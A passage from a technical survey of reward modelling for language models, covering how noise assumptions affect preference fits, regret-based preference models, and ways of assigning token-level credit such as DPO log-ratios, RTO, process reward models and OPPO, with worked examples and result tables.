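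| Assumed noise | Difference implied by 73.1% | Difference implied by 88.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Bradley–Terry with 10% random choices | 1.13 | 2.49 | 2.19 |
| Normal | 0.87 | 1.67 | 1.91 |

The change in ratios means that the assumption affects how much better one improvement is than another, as well as the unit of measurement.

An unknown overall scale does little harm in practice. The best policy depends on $\hat r/\beta$, so developers who choose $\beta$ by testing the trained model correct for the scale even if they don't know its value. But a single $\beta$ cannot correct for noise that varies between prompts. If labellers' preferences are equally strong on two prompts but they make more mistakes on the harder one, the fitted reward differences between responses to that prompt will be smaller, and training will change the model's behaviour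 less on it.

Learning the reward and the labellers' choice rule together may be hard. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report results by Armstrong and Mindermann on the related problem of learning both from a single stream of behaviour. A learner that favours the simplest combined explanation always has degenerate solutions available, which explain the behaviour without capturing what the person wants.

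### Unknown variance and anchors

One way to relax the assumption of constant noise is a Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\omega$. A response that divides opinion can then have a large $\omega$. With $F$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of preferring $y$ to $z$ is

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ z \mid x) = F\!\left(\frac{\mu(x,y) - \mu(x,z)}{\sqrt{\omega(x,y)^2 + \omega(x,z)^2}}\right).$$

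Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that preferences can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation of the reward. Adding a constant to all the means leaves every preference probability unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant and the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt.

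Their remedy is to add two coarse labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. Each records whether the response's quality exceeds a threshold, with $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, so together they sort responses into something like bad, normal and good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and let $z_k = F^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$\omega = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \omega z_1.$$

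Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. Then $z_1 \approx 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the mean and the standard deviation are both about 2. If the response exceeded the lower threshold 97.7% of the time instead, the mean would still be 2, but the standard deviation would be 1.

The formula uses only the anchor probabilities, so with unlimited anchor labels the comparisons would be unnecessary. The missing information therefore comes from rating responses individually. The thresholds also set the reward's zero point and unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a temperature scale.

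Existing preference datasets often lack such ratings, so Fang and colleagues scored each response with either Skywork, an open reward model, or a DeepSeek-V4 model. They used quantiles of those scores as the thresholds. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two benchmarks for reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The anchor labels come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Training data | Test | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
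|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9 | 60.3 | 61.4 |

Without anchors, letting the variance vary improved accuracy little or not at all, as the theory would suggest. Adding anchors helped a lot on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. The gains are hard to attribute to identification alone, because the anchor labels convey a strong model's judgement, which could improve accuracy by itself. The fitted functions give more specific support for the role of identification, since their estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors, and anchors weakened this correlation.

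### Three ways in which returns fail

So far, we have assumed that labellers judge trajectories by their returns. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this assumption for fragments of trajectories, such as the short video clips used to train robots. They call a model of preferences identifiable if every pair of reward and discount factor that fits unlimited data has the same optimal policies as the true pair. They show that the return model is not identifiable in three situations.

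The first is noiseless choice. As in the earlier comparison of random policies, a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a gamble is worth taking. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe 0 and an equal chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Gambling is better here but would be worse if the prize were 9, and a noiseless labeller ranks the outcomes identically in both cases. Knox and colleagues also construct a failure without chance, in which every fragment has a fixed length. Suppose leaving a maze directly gives a reward of −10, and a detour takes two steps that each give either −4 or −6. A labeller who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit with either value, but the detour as a whole is better only if each step gives −4.

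The second situation is a task whose episodes vary in length. If both fragments in each comparison have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no preference, with or without noise, but it can change which behavior is best. An agent that loses 1 per step hurries to finish, while one that gains 1 per step avoids finishing. In the running example, subtracting 2 from every token's word reward gives "Yes sir" a return of −3 and "Yes" a return of −2, so the shorter response becomes best. Comparing complete responses of different lengths would reveal the change.

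In the third situation, the comparisons are between single steps, so discounting has no effect and the data contain no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models fall into this situation because they treat a whole response as one step. This is harmless while the response remains a single action, but the discount example shows what can go wrong when developers then optimise the score token by token with an arbitrary $\gamma$.

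### The regret model

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a fragment by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Write $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ for the values and advantages under an optimal policy. The regret of a fragment $\zeta$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\zeta) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

and the probability of preferring $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$ is $\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\zeta_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\zeta_1)\big)$.

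One illustration compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because it doesn't include the crash. The second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

The regret model is identifiable because a fragment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the fragments that labellers rank highest show which actions are optimal in each state. This holds even when the preferences have no noise and the discount factor is unknown. The model requires labellers to recognise good decisions, which is harder where they have little expertise, and to ignore luck. In the gamble with a prize of 11, it predicts that people prefer gambling and losing 10 to taking the safe 0, because gambling was the right decision.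 Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and some cells contained a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. Participants learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

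| Model | Average loss on held-out preferences | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the choices better, though both models left much unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in returns, people tended to prefer the fragment that improved the van's position more.

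The researchers also fitted rewards to subsets of the data and tested the resulting policies. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The researchers had collected some of the data solely to help the return model. Without these data, its policy was worse than moving at random.

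The study is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a fragment. It is weaker evidence about luck, because the van's moves had no random outcomes. Participants had also learned the true rewards in advance, which labellers of language models cannot do.

### Complete responses and fragments

For complete responses to one prompt, the two models make identical predictions. Appending a token is deterministic, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of a response is then

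$$\mathrm{regret}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V^*(s_t) - r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})\big] = V^*(x) - R(y),$$

because the intermediate values cancel and the value after the end token is zero. The term $V^*(x)$ is the same for both responses and drops out of the comparison, so $\mathrm{regret}(z) - \mathrm{regret}(y) = R(y) - R(z)$. In the example, $V^*(x) = 3$, and the four responses have regrets of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary comparisons of complete responses therefore can't show which model labellers follow, and developers who use only such comparisons don't need to know.

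For a fragment that starts in state $s$ and stops in an unfinished state $s'$, the cancellation leaves $V^*(s) - V^*(s')$ minus the fragment's return. The value of the stopping point no longer disappears. Suppose a labeller compares "Yes" and "No" as openings:

| | End-token reward | Word reward |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of "Yes" and "No" | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Preference for "Yes" under the return model | 50% | 88.1% |
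| Regrets of "Yes" and "No" | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Preference for "Yes" under the regret model | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Under the return model, this comparison would distinguish the two rewards, which is why comparisons of all fragments determine the reward exactly in Skalse and colleagues' table. Under the regret model, no comparison of fragments could distinguish them, because potential shaping leaves the advantages unchanged. Whether judgements of partial responses can reveal the token rewards therefore depends on how labellers judge those responses. Someone who prefers "Yes" as an opening is probably thinking about the answers it leads to, which is closer to the regret model.

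If labellers judge by regret but developers fit the return model, the fitted token rewards are optimal advantages. Without discounting, that mistake alone is harmless, because the advantages of a complete response sum to $R(y) - V^*(x)$, which gives the same preferences between responses to $x$ as $R(y)$ does. But if all the fragments have equal length, the fit also can't determine a constant added to every token's reward, and an arbitrary value for it would push the trained model towards longer or shorter responses.

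In conversations, the two models can differ even for complete episodes. If two equally skilled sales agents meet different customers and one gets a higher price, the return model predicts a preference for the luckier agent, while the regret model predicts indifference.

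## Dividing one judgement among many tokens

Credit assignment means deciding how much each token contributed to the judgement of the whole response. When a labeller prefers "Yes sir" to "No", the label covers five tokens, counting the end tokens, and contains no separate information about any of them. Comparisons determine token rewards only up to potential shaping, so many divisions of the score fit the labellers' choices equally well and share the same best policy. A method for dividing the score is therefore useful only if it makes imperfect training faster or more stable.

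One way to give credit a definite meaning is to ask what would have happened with a different token. Zhang defines the credit of an action $a$ in state $s$ as a contrast,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q}\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']\big],$$

where $q$ is a chosen distribution over alternative actions and the same policy finishes the response in both cases. The answer depends on these choices. In the running example, where the four responses have returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the example policy averages 2.2 after "Yes", which it writes 70% of the time, and 0.5 after "No". The credit for "Yes" is 1.7 if the alternative is always "No", but 0.51 if the alternative is a random draw from the policy, which makes the contrast equal to the advantage. If the model continued in the best possible way instead, "Yes" would be worth 2 more than "No".

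### Fitting a score for each token

The most direct method replaces the response's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with a sum of token scores. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, analyse this for linear rewards $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists known features of the prefix and token, and $\theta$ contains unknown weights. They choose $\theta$ to maximise

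$$\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_\theta(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t^-, a_t^-)\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the two sums, so the features determine how each sum is divided among its tokens. Suppose each word has the same score wherever it appears and the end token scores zero. The four returns then require "sir" to score 1 and "Yes" to score 2 more than "No", so the scores are fixed except for a constant shared by "Yes" and "No". A network that reads the whole prefix isn't restricted in this way and could fit the same data by assigning each entire return to the end token.

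### Spreading the reward model's score

Chan and colleagues divide an ordinary reward model's score among the tokens of the response. Reward models are usually transformers, networks in which each position's output is a weighted average over the positions available to it, with weights called attention. Chan and colleagues take the last layer's attention at the position where the model outputs its score, average it over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescale it to add up to one over the response. A token with weight $\alpha_t$ receives $\alpha_t\,\hat r(x,y)$. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

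Attention weights are never negative, so every token in a response gets a reward of the same sign, even the tokens that form a mistake in an otherwise good response. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A less obvious problem is that the weights depend on the finished response. Suppose the reward model gives "Yes sir" a score of 3, with half the attention on "Yes", and gives "Yes" alone a score of 2, with a fifth of the attention on "Yes" and the rest on the token that ends the response. After the first word, the rewards still to come are 1.5 if the model adds "sir" and 1.6 if it stops. PPO credits a token with the rewards from that token onwards, so it would push the model towards stopping, although "Yes sir" has the higher score. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally safe because a token can't affect them, but here the second token changes the reward for "Yes".

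Chan and colleagues present the method as potential shaping, with a potential equal to the score times the attention accumulated so far. A potential must depend only on the prefix, but for sampled responses this quantity also depends on tokens the model hasn't written yet. The total reward for each response doesn't change, so the best policy stays the same, but PPO's usual gradient may not point towards it.

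The experiments compared three ways of paying out the same total. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and model | All at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J (6B) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
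| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7B) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Using attention to divide the reward clearly helped with film reviews but made no clear difference to summaries. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly, which ignores which tokens mattered, achieved about six sevenths of the gain. When the researchers made the film reviews longer, training with all the reward at the end often collapsed, but the runs that didn't collapse did about as well as those with shorter texts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more stable training.

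Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, replaced attention with SHAP and LIME, two methods that mask parts of the text and measure how the score changes. These methods can identify tokens that lower the score, but the researchers applied a softmax to the contributions, which makes every share positive and discards the sign. They also tried mixtures, choosing the weights over 25 short training trials. The table gives win rates in per cent against the model before reinforcement learning, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and adjusted for length.

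| Division of the score | HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned mixture | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned mixture | 51.0 | 59.6 |

SHAP did better than the end-only reward on one dataset and worse on the other, and adding attention to the best mixture lowered its performance. Training with the tuned mixtures also continued from the best trial, an advantage the end-only baseline didn't have. These results give little reason to prefer one explanation method over another, and they don't include a control that spreads the reward evenly across tokens.

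### Deriving DPO from token rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Its original 2023 derivation treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss in the token-level Markov decision process, and their derivation produces a reward for every token.

They begin with the usual objective, including its KL penalty. As before, $sa$ is the prefix $s$ followed by token $a$. The values under the best policy satisfy the soft Bellman equations

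$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(sa), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. The equations are "soft" because the second one replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth function that approaches the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\big([Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)]/\beta\big).$$

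Taking the logarithm of the policy and substituting the first equation for $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(sa) - V^*(s).$$

The right side is the original token reward after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel and the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = R(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

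Two responses to the same prompt share the initial value $V^*(x)$, so it cancels in their comparison. The Bradley–Terry probability then contains only policies:

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})}\Big).$$

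DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts $\pi_\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This does not require estimating $r$ or $V^*$.

In the running example, let $\beta = 1$ and let the reference policy give each branch a probability of 0.5. Working backwards with the end-token reward,

$$V^*(\text{Yes}) = \log\big(\tfrac12 e^3 + \tfrac12 e^2\big) = 2.620, \qquad V^*(\text{No}) = \log\big(\tfrac12 e^1 + \tfrac12 e^0\big) = 0.620,$$

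$$V^*(x) = \log\big(\tfrac12 e^{2.620} + \tfrac12 e^{0.620}\big) = 2.054.$$

| Token | Reference probability | Best policy | DPO reward (log-ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.881 | +0.566 |
| "sir" after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.731 | +0.380 |
| end after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.269 | −0.620 |
| "No" | 0.5 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
| "sir" after "No" | 0.5 | 0.731 | +0.380 |
| end after "No" | 0.5 | 0.269 | −0.620 |

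The end token after "sir" is certain under both policies, so its reward is 0. In "Yes sir", the rewards of 0.566 for "Yes" and 0.380 for "sir" sum to 0.946, which is the return of 3 minus the initial value of 2.054. Starting from the word reward instead of the end-token reward gives the same table.

### Where DPO's division comes from

The labellers' choices determine only sums over complete responses, yet DPO's token rewards in the example are unique. The extra information comes from the fact that the policy's probabilities must add up to one in every state:

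$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(s,a)/\beta\big) = 1.$$

In the example, the comparisons left five numbers undetermined, one for each state in which the model has to choose. Normalisation adds one equation for each of these states, which determines all five.

The division therefore depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy started with "Yes" 90% of the time, the reward for "Yes" would fall from 0.566 to 0.090, even if the labellers made the same choices. The log-ratio measures how much more often the best policy writes a token than the reference policy does, so a good token that the reference policy already wrote often gets little reward.

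A negative token reward is not evidence that the token was a mistake. The response "Yes" has a total DPO reward of −0.054, although labellers prefer it to two of the three alternatives. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average DPO reward over text from the reference policy is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative once training changes the policy. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so the rewards of those responses should fall on average during DPO. They did fall in the researchers' runs, while the gap to the rejected responses widened.

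Real datasets also contain few comparisons for each prompt. Suppose labellers compare only "Yes sir" with "No" and choose "Yes sir" 95.3% of the time. DPO then needs a difference of 3 between the two sums, and very different policies achieve it:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.953 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "sir" after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of stopping after "No" | 0.5 | 0.045 |
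| DPO reward for "Yes" | 0.645 | 0 |
| DPO reward for "sir" | 0 | 0.588 |

All the credit goes to "Yes" under policy A and to "sir" under policy B, and both policies fit the data perfectly. The network and what it learned from other prompts determine which policy training finds. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the best policy for any token reward, but a trained model's log-ratios may not identify the tokens the labellers cared about.

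### The 2024 evidence for DPO's token credit

Rafailov and colleagues looked for such credit in Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post about a job interview, the writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became 250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. The log-ratios changed most at the two errors and little on the other tokens, even though the second error followed the first.

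This was an early sign that a label for a whole response can produce credit for particular tokens. But it was only a visual check of a few hand-edited summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues called for larger studies. The planted errors were also obvious, so the check can't show how often log-ratios locate the subtler features behind real preferences.

Their second experiment used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If the policy is optimal, the rewards collected so far (which include the reference policy's log-probability) plus the value of the current prefix equal the prefix's log-probability times $\beta$, up to a constant. Searching for probable text is then the same as searching for text with a high reward. On 256 test posts, GPT-4 chose the model's summaries over the dataset's preferred ones 10–15% more often with five beams than without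 the search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate dropped.

The result fits the theory, but it is indirect evidence about credit assignment. Beam search can also improve models without preference training, and a log-probability can rank complete summaries well even if it is divided among tokens arbitrarily.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues provide a more quantitative test by using DPO's log-ratios to train another policy. In their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), developers first train a model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ with DPO. They then run PPO from the original reference model with the reward

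$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbf{1}[t = T]\,\beta_3\,\hat r(x,y).$$

The first term is DPO's token reward, the second is the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the third is an ordinary reward model's score at the end token. Zhong and colleagues include the third term to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

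The experiments trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and varied where PPO received the DPO reward. The table gives scores, adjusted for length or style, on two benchmarks in which a language model judges responses.

| Method | Where the DPO reward goes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | – | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | Not used | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | Each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
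| RTO by sentence | End of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO at the end | End token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Shaping only | Each token, with the total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The three RTO versions use the same total reward, so their results differ because of where they place it. On both benchmarks, finer placement gave better results. The shaping-only version performed about as well as full RTO, even though its DPO rewards cancel over the response and leave the reward model's score as the total. DPO's division of the reward thus helped PPO learn without changing which policy was best. RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data.

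The experiment has no version that spreads the same total credit evenly across the tokens, so it doesn't show that DPO put the credit on the right ones. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, spreading the credit evenly was enough to produce most of the gain. The comparison with PPO is also imperfect, because the PPO baseline used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one.

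### Step labels and process reward models

Developers can also collect more labels instead of dividing one. In process supervision, people judge each step of a response, such as a line in a mathematical solution. This adds information that comparisons of complete responses lack. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) points out that step labels can expose an error in the middle of a solution that still ends with the right answer. A process reward model is a network trained to predict these judgements, so it can score the steps of new responses.

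Step labels are expensive, and Koo and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about fine-grained judgements. Step labels also suit algebra, where a line is right or wrong, better than a friendly greeting, where there is no clear answer to whether the third word is helpful.

Programs can also produce step labels. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. OmegaPRM uses less computation by searching for errors with a divide-and-conquer strategy. Both methods need a way to judge the finished continuations. An answer checker can do this for mathematics, but preference data would require a reward model, whose errors would carry over into the step labels.

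Developers must then decide how to combine the step scores. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to sound steps and 0.1 to wrong ones. A solution with five sound steps and one wrong one has a sum of 4.6, while a correct solution with three steps has only 2.7. Maximising the sum rewards padding and can hide an error. PURE, another method that Zhang covers, instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps. The two solutions then start with values of 0.1 and 0.9, so the correct one ranks higher.

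### Advantages as step rewards

The padding problem arises because a step's score can mean different things. If the score estimates the chance of eventually succeeding from that point, it is a value, and adding up values counts the same success many times. Scoring each step by the change in value from one step to the next avoids this.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy $\mu$ can serve as step rewards. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ for its expected return when the advantages of $\mu$ replace that reward. Then

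$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J_r(\pi) - J_r(\mu).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so both rewards rank all policies identically. For a response, summing $A^\mu(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^\mu(sa) - V^\mu(s)$ over the tokens makes the values telescope, leaving $R(x,y) - V^\mu(x)$. The policy $\mu$ can be the model in training, an older version or a different model, and it doesn't have to be good. If the advantages are only estimates, the theorem bounds the resulting loss by the estimation error times a factor that grows with the number of steps.

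In the running example, several valid divisions now exist side by side:

| Division | "Yes" | "sir" | end | Total for "Yes sir" | Total for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-token reward | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Word reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DPO log-ratios | 0.566 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.946 | −2.054 |
| Advantages of the example policy | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.31 | −1.69 |

In every row, the totals of the two responses differ by 3. DPO gives "Yes" more credit than "sir", while the advantages give "sir" more credit because the example policy usually begins with "Yes" but rarely adds "sir".

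Action values $Q^\mu$ lack this guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a counterexample with two steps. The first action gives no reward and leads to state $b$ or $c$. The second action gives a reward of 1 or 0 in $b$, and 2/3 or 1/2 in $c$. The best plan is to go to $b$ and get the reward of 1. Let $\mu$ be a policy that goes to $b$ and always chooses the worse second action. In the table, the learner chooses the better second action.

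| Route | True return | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $b$ | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of $Q^\mu$ goes to $c$ and loses 1/3, because the first $Q^\mu$ already includes what $\mu$ would earn at the second step and the learner then adds a second-step reward to it. Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using an estimated $Q$ in place of a reward is theoretically incorrect. We can't tell from one constructed example how often this causes harm in practice, but subtracting the value of the previous prefix removes the problem and takes little extra work.

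An advantage can be a valid reward and still be useless for learning. If $\mu$ fails from every unfinished prefix, its values stay at zero until the end, so its advantages are the same as the end-token reward. A useful $\mu$ has to succeed from some prefixes and fail from others.

Estimating the advantages can also take a lot of computation. According to Zhang, VinePPO samples $K$ continuations from a prefix and uses their average reward as the prefix's value. If half of the continuations succeed, the standard error is 0.17 with nine samples and 0.05 with a hundred. Most single tokens change the chance of success by far less than 0.05. Sampling a hundred continuations at every position of a 500-token response would require 50,000 continuations, so some methods, such as SPO, assign credit to longer segments instead.

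### Token credit from a known answer

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimate these values without sampling continuations. Their method applies to problems with verifiable rewards, where developers know the correct answer. A language model computes the probability of each token twice, once with the correct answer added to the prompt and once without it. The ratio $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the token points towards success. Adding up the logarithms gives a running estimate of the chance that the response will be correct:

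$$V_{t+1} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log \lambda_t\Big), \qquad A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

Suppose the chance of success starts at 50% and two tokens in a row have $\lambda_t = 3$. The first raises the chance to 75% and the second to 90%, so their advantages are 0.25 and 0.15. The second advantage is smaller because the same ratio changes the chance less when the outcome is nearly settled. With exact ratios, the advantages add up to the final reward minus the initial chance of success. With estimated ratios, their sum differs from this total by an amount that grows with length.

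The training method keeps only the size of each $A_t$. The sign of a token's credit depends on whether the whole response is correct, so tokens start with positive credit in correct responses and negative credit in wrong ones. A final step normalises the credits across the group. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with versions of this method and with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage.

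| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| Token log-ratios alone | 73.6 | 46.5 |
| OPPO with signs from the tokens | 71.8 | 43.0 |
| OPPO | 76.0 | 49.5 |
| OPPO with a 32B model computing the ratios | 77.4 | 51.3 |

Log-ratios alone gave tokens different weights but improved results very little, which shows that a token-level reward isn't automatically better than a uniform one. Setting the sign of the credit token by token performed worse than GRPO, because text that resembled the correct answer earned credit even within faulty reasoning. These ratios compare a model with and without the answer, so the result doesn't carry over directly to DPO's ratios, but it is a reason to test token credit against a uniform baseline. The 3.1-point gain on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 runs, is also small in absolute terms, since it corresponds to solving about one more of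 the 30 problems.

OPPO's advantage over GRPO was much larger on long responses. For MATH-500 responses of up to 256 tokens, GRPO reached 88.5% and OPPO 89.2%. For responses of more than 1,024 tokens, GRPO reached 52.0% and OPPO 62.8%, though the two methods may have given long responses to different problems. Li and colleagues expected this pattern, because a long response contains more tokens written after the outcome is practically decided, and GRPO still gives all of them full credit. This effect of length may also help explain why PPO's token-level critic did not visibly improve on GRPO on the short problems of GSM8K.

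## How much more data trajectory-level feedback requires

Step labels contain more information than one judgement of a whole response, so a learner that gets only the single judgement might need far more responses. Theorists test this by comparing the sample complexity of learning from each kind of feedback. Sample complexity is the number of trajectories a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Most of the results below concern offline learning, where the learner gets a fixed set of trajectories from the reference policy and can't request more.

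### Two notions of coverage

If the reference policy rarely does what a better policy would do, its trajectories contain little evidence about the better policy. Coverage measures this mismatch. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$, and let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. The two coverage ratios are

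$$C_{\mathrm{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tau)}.$$

Both equal 1 when the two policies agree, and larger values mean worse coverage. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ never exceeds $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, because the probability of a state and action is the total probability of the trajectories that pass through them.

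Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between A and B. The reference policy flips a fair coin each time, and the target policy always chooses A. If the state records only the step number, the target is twice as likely as the reference to choose A at each step, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}} = 2$. The target always produces 20 As, while the reference does so with probability $2^{-20}$, so $C_{\mathrm{traj}} = 2^{20}$, about a million.

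The relevant ratio depends on how the choices determine the return. If each choice adds its own amount and the labels are exact totals, the learner must find 21 unknowns: a base total and the effect of switching each of the 20 choices. Twenty-one sufficiently varied trajectories determine these, and the learner can then calculate the return of 20 As without having observed that sequence. If the returns of different sequences were unrelated, the learner would have to observe that sequence itself, which appears about once in a million trajectories.

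### From totals to step rewards

Theorists had generally considered labels for whole trajectories much harder to learn from than step labels, because the standard analysis involves $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues prove that they are no harder, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$. Their learner chooses step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals $R$:

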